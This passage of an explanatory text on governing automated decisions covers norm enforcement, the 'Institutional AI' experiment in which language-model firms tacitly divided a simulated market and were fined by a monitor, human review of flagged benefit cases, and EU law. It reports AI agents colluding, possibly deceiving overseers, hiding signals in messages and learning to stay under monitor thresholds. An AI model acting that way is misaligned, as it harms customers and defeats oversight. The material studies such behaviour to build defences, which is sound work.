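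Regimentation works only for what the software controls. Noriega and colleagues point out that a bank can program an account so that it never becomes overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. Similarly, a marketplace can reject a malformed offer but can't make a seller ship the goods. Artikis and colleagues think the opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited.

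Enforcing norms by passing every message through the institution's software has drawbacks even where it works. A fault in the software stops every agent, and an agent with a good reason to break a rule can't do so. For example, a portal that refused late objections would turn away a tenant who had been in hospital.

Enforcement leaves room for such exceptions, but the harm happens first. Someone also has to detect the violation, identify who is responsible and impose a sanction that matters to them. If an excluded agent can come back under a new name, exclusion achieves little. For tenants' agents, the rent office could combine the two methods:

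| Norm | Method | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A report must identify the tenant and the date of the change | The portal refuses incomplete reports | The date may be false |
| An agent may open only its own tenant's file | The portal blocks access to other files | Someone may have stolen a login |
| The tenant must report within 14 days | The portal accepts late reports and flags them for an official | The office may never hear of the change |
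| The reported income must be correct | The office compares reports with payslips | Cash wages may leave no record |

### Violations that a monitor misses

The last two problems in the table arise because the office doesn't see the event that matters. It can check the reports it receives, but a tenant who earns cash and reports nothing looks like a tenant whose income hasn't changed. Better software would not help unless it had another source of information, such as employers' records. Collecting more records intrudes on the privacy of every tenant, including those who comply.

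In other cases observers can see an act but cannot tell what it means. If two sellers raise their prices on the same day, they may have agreed to do so, or both may be paying more for the same raw material. A rule against simultaneous price rises would be easy to monitor, but it would catch innocent sellers and miss two that agreed to raise their prices a week apart.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 40 out of 1,040 agents break a rule, and a monitor detects a quarter of violations but also flags 2% of the agents that comply. It will flag 10 violators and 20 innocent agents. An institution that fined every flagged agent would be wrong two times out of three, so somebody needs to examine the flagged cases before a serious sanction.

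### How large a sanction has to be

Because monitors miss some violations, a sanction that only cancels the gain is too small. Suppose a seller's agent can gain 40 euros by taking payment for goods it never ships. The marketplace catches it with probability 0.25, but even then the agent keeps the gain. With a sanction of S euros, cheating brings an average gain of 40 − 0.25 × S, compared with 0 for honesty. A risk-neutral agent, which maximizes its average gain, therefore stops cheating if 0.25 × S > 40, or S > 160. If the marketplace also takes back the 40 euros when it catches the agent, a fine above 120 euros is enough, because the total loss is still above 160.

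The figure of 160 euros is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Calculation | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 0.25 | 160 |
| The marketplace also sanctions 5% of honest agents by mistake | 40 / (0.25 − 0.05) | 200 |
| The sanction comes late, so the agent gives it only 80% of its weight | 40 / (0.25 × 0.8) | 200 |
| The agent learns to hide, and the chance of detection falls to 0.10 | 40 / 0.10 | 400 |
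| The agent cheats five times before a single check | 200 / 0.25 | 800 |

False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent that may be punished even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. A sanction below 160 euros might deter a cautious agent, while a risk-seeking one might require a sanction above that amount.

A higher sanction can't always compensate for poor detection. An agent with 100 euros in its account can't pay 160, and the marketplace may not be able to collect the rest from the person behind it. The calculation also assumes that the agent takes the probability of detection and the size of the sanction into account. A simple trading program might ignore both, and a language model might misjudge them. The marketplace therefore has to observe how agents respond instead of relying on the formula.

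### Two firms that divide a market

In the January 2026 preprint *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested sanctions on language-model agents in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that language models playing two such firms tended to divide the market between them without communicating directly or being told to collude.

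The numbers from that earlier study show why dividing the market is attractive. There are two products, and the price of each is 100 minus half its total output. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses the best quantities given what the other produces, the result is the competitive benchmark, called the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it has a monopoly there:

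| | Competitive benchmark | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its dearer product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Each firm gains about $356 a round, while customers get fewer units at a higher price.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the "ungoverned" regime, the prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and to explore different strategies. In the "constitutional" regime, the prompt also contained a written notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. The notice carried no penalties. This regime is unrelated to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. In the "institutional" regime, software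 monitored the market and imposed sanctions.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six configurations. The researchers ran every configuration 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

### The governance graph

The institutional regime is based on a governance graph, a public diagram of the legal states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It can return to good standing when a warning or suspension expires or after it changes its behaviour. The graph is stored in a file with the thresholds and penalties, and a digital fingerprint identifies the version that applied in each run.

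Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle detects possible violations from public market data using fixed thresholds, without a language model. It looks for four signals: firms that change output together, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm that concentrates on one product. When the Oracle opens a case, the rules in the file select a move. The Controller then checks that the graph allows the move, carries it out and records it in a log that nobody can edit.

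A warning costs nothing. Fines rise with repeated violations, from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of improved behaviour earn a credit, which lowers the fine by one level. A suspended firm can't produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The scheme relies on enforcement while a firm is active, because the software never changes the firm's production decision, and on regimentation once the firm is suspended.

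Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues justify this design with the deterrence condition from the seller's example, in which the expected sanction must at least match the gain from collusion. With the profits in the table above, a 35% fine on a divided market comes to $630. A fine of that size lasting one round deters a firm that gains $356 only if the chance of being fined is above 56%. With a 75% fine, the necessary chance falls to 26%, and with a 100% fine, to 20%. Because the fines escalate, the institution can start with mild penalties without relying on them to deter collusion.

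### Results of the experiment

The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by measuring how far a single firm dominated a product and how far a firm specialised in one product, both relative to the competitive benchmark. In the example, complete division raises the first measure, the sum of the squared market shares, from 0.54 to 1, which is 86% above the benchmark and counts as severe.

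| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institutional regime reduced the mean tier in all six configurations, while the written notice lowered it in four and raised it in two:

| Configuration | Mean tier when ungoverned | Change with the written notice | Change with the governance graph |
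|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The notice also repeated the firms' goal of setting quantities to maximise their own profit, which had made dividing the market attractive. The researchers tested only one wording, and a different one might have worked better or worse.

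Runs with the same model are not fully independent, so the researchers also compared the regimes using only the six configuration averages. In this test, the probability of such a consistent difference arising by chance was about 3%, the lowest value possible with six pairs. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size for other models is uncertain.

The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. According to one notice from round 25, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in penalties, faced a rate of 100% and had completed no clean rounds towards relief. Total profits were about 16% lower than in the ungoverned regime, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines, so the figure doesn't measure what customers gained.

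### Doubts about the market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own framework in a simulated market and graded the results on the same two measures that the Oracle monitored. In every round, the institutional notices also included each firm's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would score better even if fines had no effect on it. The constitutional notice also prohibited specialisation, but it provided no feedback during the game. A fourth regime with the institutional notices but no fines would separate the effect of advice from that of sanctions.

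The researchers tried several versions of the penalties and kept one that reduced severe collusion. They then left that version unchanged and collected new runs for the comparison, which is good practice. But the constitutional regime was one fixed text, so the experiment compares a tuned institution with an alternative that may have been less refined.

It is also uncertain whether all of this behaviour is collusion, because the measures describe the shape of the market and can't be used to determine whether the agents meant to cooperate. Earlier research cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggests that some patterns resembling collusion arise because algorithms explored too few strategies. Other work found that certain learning methods reach the competitive result in this kind of market. High prices harm customers whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy, since better exploration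 might solve the problem without fines.

The researchers acknowledge that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test. Real firms sign contracts, hold private information, and enter and leave markets. Agents could also learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. In their review of related research, they mention two problems that an Oracle limited to market data would miss. Agents can hide signals in ordinary messages, and several disclosures that are harmless on their own can together reveal forbidden information. For example, one agent could disclose a tenant's employer and another her job title, which together might reveal her salary.

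A stronger test would have a separate team run the market, with more than two firms, agents that can talk to each other, and a measure of harm that the Oracle doesn't monitor, such as the price customers pay.

### Proposals for governing AI agents

The market experiment is part of a larger proposal. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written instructions cannot guarantee good behaviour, because capable models may develop goals of their own, treat rules as non-binding and deceive their overseers. Even agents that behave well alone can collude when they interact. They therefore propose designing the environment so that compliance is each agent's best option. A governance graph would define who can act, what others can observe, which acts carry a penalty and how the institution records and reviews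 evidence.

The proposal responds to a 2025 recommendation by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind that markets for AI agents use permanent digital identities, records that nobody can alter and contracts that software can verify. A permanent identity would make it harder for an excluded agent to return under another name.

Pierucci and colleagues make a reasonable case for not relying on instructions alone, but their argument also raises a problem for fines. In the market experiment, the prompt told each agent to maximise profit, so a fine worked against that goal. If a model secretly pursued something else, losing money might not change its behaviour, and a model that can deceive its developers may also be able to deceive a monitor. Blocking an agent's access works whatever its goal is, but only for acts that the institution controls. The experiment supports using sanctions on agents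 that seek profit, but it does not test them on agents with hidden goals, which motivate much of the theory.

Other work from 2026 does not fill this gap. Neither Ruan's survey of OpenClaw nor the contracts that Blycha and colleagues propose test sanctions on agents. Ghoroghi wants developers to reuse older research on electronic institutions. That research offers tested ideas about roles and protocols, but its systems were not built for agents that can reinterpret a rule written in ordinary language.

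Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest, but have not tried, using the record of warnings and fines to train models, a method they call reinforcement learning through institutional feedback. A model trained this way might learn to compete, or it might learn which forms of collusion the Oracle's four signals fail to detect.

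## Giving people the power to intervene

In the market experiment, one program detected violations and another imposed the fines. If the rent office worked that way, a tenant whose letter spent six days in the post would need somebody who could stop the process and listen to her.

An "Override" button on the caseworker's screen achieves nothing if she needs her manager's permission to press it, or if the program deducts the money the night before she opens the file. So the office has to decide who may stop, correct, overrule or change each step before anyone designs a screen. Sileno calls this social operationalisation, which means turning a norm into a procedure with people in it. He points out that different ways of enforcing the same duty place different burdens on those people.

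### Two powers behind every duty

In the library example, the lender gained a power to declare a violation once the due date had passed. Sileno's slides extend this to a general rule that every duty comes with two powers, one to declare it fulfilled and one to declare it violated. If John owes Paul money, John's payment gives Paul the first power, and the end of the payment period gives Paul the second. With the rent office in Paul's place, provision 2 looks like this:

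```
report_duty -> {
  tenant.#report => +power {
    holder: office
    action: #declare_fulfilment { item: report_duty }
    consequence: +report_duty.fulfilled
  }
  deadline_passed => +power {
    holder: office
    action: #declare_violation { item: report_duty }
    consequence: +report_duty.violated
  }
}
```

A tenant who reports on day 20 can end up with both statuses: she was late, and she no longer has to report. That is sensible, but the frame is incomplete. Suppose the office declares a violation on day 15, and the next day it receives the letter she posted on day 10. Neither power lets anyone withdraw the mistaken declaration, so the office needs a third power to do so. Having a power also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The office could leave her report unanswered for months, so it should have a duty to respond within, say, five working days.

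In the payment example, Sileno gives both powers to the claimant, Paul, which works well because Paul knows whether he has received the money. In his example of a smoking ban, anyone may declare the violation. Designers can choose a different holder for each power. For the rent allowance, the online portal could declare the duty fulfilled as soon as a complete report arrives in time, because a mistake in the tenant's favour does little harm and the office can correct it later. A mistaken declaration of violation may cost the tenant money, so it matters more who holds that power.

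### Software, a caseworker or a tribunal

| Holder of the power to declare a violation | What happens after the deadline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program declares the violation at once | The tenant has to start a dispute to present her side |
| Caseworker | The program raises a flag, and the caseworker asks the tenant for her reasons and decides | The caseworker works for the office that made the claim, and may have little time |
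| Tribunal | The office applies to the tribunal, which hears both sides | The procedure may cost far more than the sum in dispute |

Leaving the power to intervene with the software costs the least, and the software treats equal inputs equally. However, it can consider a postmark only if somebody has entered the date, and it relies on the tenant to object, which many people never do. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites a finding that defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Tenants who deal regularly with a benefits office may respond more often, but a design that relies on objections will miss everyone who doesn't object.

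Who should have the power to declare a violation depends on what the declaration leads to. If a violation produces only a reminder letter, the software can reasonably declare it. If the tenant could lose her allowance for several months, an independent tribunal should decide, or at least confirm the caseworker's decision before it takes effect. For an ordinary overpayment of 90 euros, a caseworker could declare the violation after hearing from the tenant, and the tenant could appeal to a tribunal.

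### The load on reviewers

Giving the power to a caseworker protects tenants only if she has time to use it properly. Suppose the scheme has 10,000 recipients and 2% of them are in violation of the reporting duty. A monitor catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not in violation | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
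| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The monitor is right about 95% of the recipients, but only 180 of its 670 flags (27%) are correct. If the software had the power to declare violations, it would put 490 innocent tenants in breach. If they objected as rarely as the debtors in Los Angeles, about 29 would object, and the false findings against the other 461 would stay on file.

Review time depends on what the office counts as review. In Los Angeles, the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. At that speed, one person could process the 670 flags in about 45 hours. The research assistants who checked similar cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes per case, which would mean 157 hours. Neither figure includes time to call the tenant.

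Suppose reviewers confirm all 180 correct flags. If they also recognise 90% of the wrong ones, they still declare 49 innocent tenants in violation. If they hurry and recognise only half, they wrongly declare 245, more than half of all declared violations.

The office can reduce the load by making the monitor flag fewer compliant tenants. Cutting wrong flags from 5% to 1% of compliant tenants would leave 278 flags, of which 65% would be right. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch the last 20 violators but add 20 flags.

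Reviewers who see only flagged cases also never learn what the monitor misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. Its experiment tested one model on one task and observed no reviewers, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure the effect. Random checks of unflagged files help, but a sample of 500 would contain only about one of the 20 missed violators.

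*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related arrangement for the main US food assistance programme. An AI system flags likely payment errors for human review, and staff can find errors it misses through ordinary review of unflagged cases. In this design, a reviewer who fails to correct a flagged error does more damage than an AI system that misses one, because nobody looks at the flagged case again. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right. A rent office where only 27% are right would waste much more work, and should give some flagged cases a second, independent review.

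An office short of staff may move people further from individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Someone over the loop could notice that 73% of flags are wrong, which a caseworker with a few files might miss, but wouldn't see the postmark on a particular letter. The office therefore needs people in more than one position.

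### Whether human review corrects mistakes

Many governments require human oversight of algorithms without checking whether people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies demand. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a news item from his university, he gives a practical reason why oversight fails, which is that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

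Reviewers can follow a program too closely or give it too little attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes examples of both. Dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI system's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their earlier habits. In another experiment, participants anchored on a score, so it did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them.

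Overriding a program can also make the result worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues on decisions to release defendants before trial. Judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. A model trained to predict the judges' own decisions was better at reducing crime than the judges, which suggests that the judges reacted to irrelevant details of individual cases. The comparison is limited because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Accuracy was also only one of the aims. In a more tentative simulation for Virginia, consistently following an algorithm's recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether that is an improvement is a political question.

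The study by Worledge and colleagues is more encouraging. They built an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. It checks a debt buyer's request against seven legal requirements. A language model first extracts relevant passages from the case file, and a program confirms that each passage appears there. After that check, the model writes a recommendation that cites the passages. A reviewer can open the original page to verify each one.

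In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews came from students who had the assistant. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt, which involves searching many pages for one figure. Gains were smaller on requirements that involved little searching.

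The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students had judged correctly. They scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on serious defects is thin. When the court should have rejected a case outright, assisted students did so in nine of 11 reviews and unassisted students in eight. The difference was larger when the court should have reduced the sum, which assisted students caught in 17 of 18 reviews and unassisted students in 11.

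The participants were students in a simulation, and real court staff have more experience and less time. But unaided review under pressure can miss defects. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help works best when a person can check an answer faster than she could find it. They cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people verify the evidence reduced this. For the rent office, this favours a flag that shows the postmark and the date of the change over a fluent paragraph about why the tenant seems to be late.

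Even a good display of a single file can't show patterns that appear only across many files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates its oversight framework with an AI system that evaluates job applicants, and distinguishes checking individual assessments from checking whether the system works properly for whole groups. The overseer's tasks include looking for discrimination against applicants whose first language isn't English. In the rent office, a caseworker might dismiss ten wrong flags without noticing that all ten tenants are paid in cash, so someone else should compare the flags across groups.

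The office should also measure its reviewers' performance. It could add files with known answers to the queue, give some of them wrong flags, and record how often reviewers correct those flags. This fits institutional oversight, Green's alternative to relying on individual overseers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, but it is slow, and a small office might struggle to produce the evidence.

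Proposals for contestable design focus more on the people affected. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues draw five features from earlier research: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The last is especially useful because a tenants' association can look for a pattern even when no individual tenant objects. However, the list only describes what to build, and a request for review does little for a tenant if the reviewer has too little time and no authority to change the result.

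### Appeals and rulings against a procedure

Sileno distinguishes appealing a single decision from quashing or overruling the process that produced it. He wants computational systems to support both, but he doesn't say what a system should do after a successful challenge, which depends on why the challenge succeeded.

A tenant may win because the office had a fact wrong, such as the date she posted her letter. She may win because the office misread the scheme and counted a repaid loan as income. Or a tribunal may rule that the office cannot let software declare violations before anyone has heard from the tenant. That ruling casts doubt on every declaration made this way, even where the tenant was late.

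| Reason for the ruling | Suspend | Reopen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | Recovery from this tenant | Her case | The fact, and its source if the same error could recur |
| A wrong reading | Recovery that depends on the reading | All cases that used it | The interpretation and the code linked to it |
| An unlawful procedure | The procedure and the effects of its past decisions | All cases decided through it | The powers: who decides, and what must happen first |

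Suspension has to come first because the other steps take time. Suppose the office recovers 90 euros in monthly instalments of 30 and takes three months to decide an objection. Without a pause, a tenant who wins her objection will already have repaid everything. A pause may tempt some people to object just to gain time, but the office can still recover the money later. The pause should cover only the deduction, so that the tenant continues to receive her monthly allowance.

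To reopen similar cases, the office must be able to find them. If the program stored only each tenant's total income, someone would have to read the files to find the 400 tenants with repaid loans. The system should therefore record the components of each income figure, along with the rule version and the interpretation. For most of the 400, the six-week period for objections will have ended. Legal systems differ on when an authority may or must reopen a final decision, so someone needs an explicit power to do it. Some rulings will also show that the office paid certain tenants too much, and the office should decide openly whether to reopen cases against them.

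A tribunal can reject a reading of the rule, but a developer has to edit the code. Until the developer has tested the edit, the program should send every affected case to a caseworker. The office should then give the tribunal or an independent auditor a list of the cases it has reopened and their results. Otherwise, nobody outside the office can tell whether the program still uses the old reading.

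An appeal about a single fact shouldn't trigger all of this. But the official who grants it should have to record whether the reason could apply to anyone else, because the tenant has no way of knowing about the other 399.

### What each person needs to see

Diver argues that the impact of coded rules depends on who can use them, for what, and at what stage. The four people most involved in the rent allowance each need different information and the power to act on it.

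| Person | Needs to see | Needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The facts used, the point that decided the result, and the deadline for objecting | Correct a fact, give a reason in her own words, object |
| Caseworker | The grounds for a flag with the original documents, and the limits of her authority | Pause the case, question the tenant, dismiss the flag |
| Judge | The rule and interpretation that applied at the time, who decided, and how many other cases are affected | Set aside the decision or the procedure |
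| Rule drafter | How the conditions combine, and which decisions officials or courts keep overturning | Test new wording and propose it to the legislature |

Some rule languages can produce an evaluation trace, a record of the steps that led to a result. OpenFisca, the tax and benefit platform, can return the intermediate values of a calculation, and the logic program for school places can list the rules and facts that support its answer. eFLINT cannot do this. For the tenant who received 500 euros from a friend, a trace could look like this:

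```
payment = 120
  reduction = 30 = 0.10 * (1300 - 1000)
    income = 1300 = 800 wages + 500 bank transfer
      bank transfer counts as income: interpretation 7
    threshold = 1000: applications up to 30 June
```

A judge can use this to find the disputed step and ask who adopted interpretation 7. The tenant needs a shorter explanation: "We counted a bank transfer of 500 euros as income. If it was the repayment of a loan, please tell us. Your allowance could then be 150 euros."

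A trace records only what the program did. If the developer left out the waiver in provision 4, the trace of a recovery decision will be complete and correct but won't show that a waiver was possible. The office should therefore also list the powers that nobody has used yet, for example "An official may waive this recovery and has not yet considered doing so."

Questions on a form can hide options in the same way. Diver warns that the questions a legal expert system asks will shape how people understand it. If the form has only a box for "monthly income", a tenant will probably enter 1,300 and never learn that the source of the money could matter. A box for other explanations would help only if somebody reads what the tenant writes there.

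Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office offers drafters a free logic visualiser, which turns a provision's if-then statements into an interactive map. A macro in the drafter's word processor converts the statements into basic code in a language called L4, and the drafter pastes the code into a website that draws the map. The drafter or a policy officer can then click on each condition to mark it as met (green) or not met (red), and the map updates to show whether the legal effect applies. For example, a drafter working on a provision for recovering overpayments of the rent allowance could include the conditions "overpaid", "not in debt counselling" and "no waiver", and check that marking any one of them as not met blocks the deduction.

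The public website isn't suitable for confidential drafts, but L4 is open source, so a drafting office could run its own version. A map of conditions also doesn't show who may decide whether a condition is met. Anyone testing the draft can click on "recovery would be unreasonable", but in a real case that click would be an official act. A version for caseworkers would need to show who has the power to decide each condition.

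Caseworkers and judges also have to read long files. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students read legal complaints. When an AI system highlighted passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is another reason to show reviewers the evidence itself instead of describing it to them.

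### Duties under EU law

European Union law requires some of these powers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or legislation authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally have to rely on legislation, so the scheme itself or another law would need to contain the safeguards.

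Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make the article harder to avoid. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated her score. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a monitor's flag could count as the decision if caseworkers almost always confirm it without examining the file. The evidence on human review therefore matters legally too, because an office may need to show that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the software, and why.

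In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, a telephone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The short message about the bank transfer gives this second kind of explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

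In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an office designing its procedure should check which version is in force.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits or reclaim them. Software that only executes rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the payment formula would fall outside it, but a monitor trained on past cases could be covered. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

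*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In its hiring example, an overseer would not have to accept the developer's statistical measure of fairness, but would have to consider EU discrimination law, which depends more on context. This gives her real authority, but it also makes it harder to prove that the system unduly influenced her, since there may be no agreed correct answer to compare her decision with.

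Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July 2026. The text released by the Council of the European Union (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The same text attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities.

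Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, those sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so an office could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. The office would gain little by waiting, because the GDPR already covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI.

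## Establishing who answers for errors

Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from the organisation that made a decision. A mistake in that decision may have come from the legislature, the legal officer, a developer, a caseworker or the company that supplied the software. If the rent office waits until an error occurs to decide which of them must respond, each can blame another.

### Who can call whom to account

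In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, the computer scientists Chopra and Singh describe accountability as a relation between two parties. One party, the account-taker, has a legitimate expectation of how the other, the account-giver, will behave, and therefore has the standing to ask it to explain its actions. For example, a patient expects her hospital to keep her records private. If the records leak, she can demand an explanation and possibly a remedy.

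Both parties to a norm must be people or organisations. A program can't be accountable, so Chopra and Singh look for the person or organisation behind it. In one hospital, the records software didn't notify nurses when a physician ordered a patient's transfer, so the nurses had to keep checking for new orders. Chopra and Singh would have the IT operator promise the hospital that it will notify the departments. The operator could still break its promise, but the hospital would know whom to ask. They worked this out on paper from an earlier case study, so they haven't shown that transfers would improve.

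They distinguish a promise to bring something about, which they call a practical commitment, from a claim that something is true, a dialectical commitment. The rent office makes both. When it sends a tenant a bill, it claims that it overpaid her and has to answer for the truth of that claim. It should also promise to put a false bill right:

```
commitment {
  account-giver: office
  account-taker: tenant
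  if:   a debt turns out to be false
  then: the office cancels it, repays the money
        and explains the mistake
}
```

The tenant can't use this promise without evidence that the debt is false. Chopra and Singh wrote in *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014) that accountability is meaningless if the account-taker can't observe the thing in question. The promise also sets no consequence for an office that ignores it. Chopra and Singh would add one as a separate requirement, such as paying interest if the office takes longer than 14 days.

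For the rent allowance, the main relations could look like this:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office | The tenant | A correct decision, and the repair of a wrong one | The record of the decision | Repayment, by order of a tribunal if necessary |
| The legal officer | The head of the office | The office's readings of the scheme | The reasons recorded for each reading | A new reading and a search for affected cases |
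| The software supplier | The office | Code that matches the approved readings | Test results and the history of changes | Repair at the supplier's expense |
| The head of the office | The legislature | The procedure as a whole | An outside audit | Suspension of the procedure, or dismissal |

According to the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026), accountability between businesses can include responsibility for handoffs, update schedules and response times for errors, so the contract with the supplier needs to cover these less obvious points. If the supplier has six months to fix a mistake, the office has to decide how to treat tenants correctly in the meantime.

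### Traceability and blame

Traceability means being able to tell who did what. Chopra and Singh consider it useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient can hold the hospital accountable for a leak even if nobody finds out which nurse was responsible. Conversely, a log might record which caseworker approved a deduction and when, but this does little to help a tenant who has no right to ask why.

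Accountability also differs from blame. A customer can hold a network provider accountable for an outage that an attacker caused. A nurse who saves a patient's life by giving a drug without authorisation has to account for breaking the rule, but Chopra and Singh point out that she might deserve a reward. The office should therefore ask for an explanation before it considers a sanction. Staff who expect punishment for every mistake they admit have good reason to hide mistakes, and the affected tenants would then wait longer for their money.

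### Where errors start

*Information requirements for enterprise systems* (2012) defines a responsibility as an agent's duty "to achieve, maintain or avoid some given state". On this definition, "the IT department is responsible for the software" is too vague, because it names no state. The office can be more specific if it goes through the places where an error can start:

| Origin | Example | Who answers | Record that would show the error |
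|---|---|---|---|
| Norm source | The office's recovery policy conflicts with a statute | The body that issued the norm, here the head of the office | The dated text and the legal advice received before adoption |
| Interpretation | The office counts repaid loans as income | The legal officer | The record of interpretive choices |
| Code | The program lacks the lower limit and calculates a negative payment | The IT department, which can turn to the supplier | The tests and the history of changes |
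| Input data | Someone entered the wrong posting date | The caseworker who accepted the date | The origin of each fact, with the original document |
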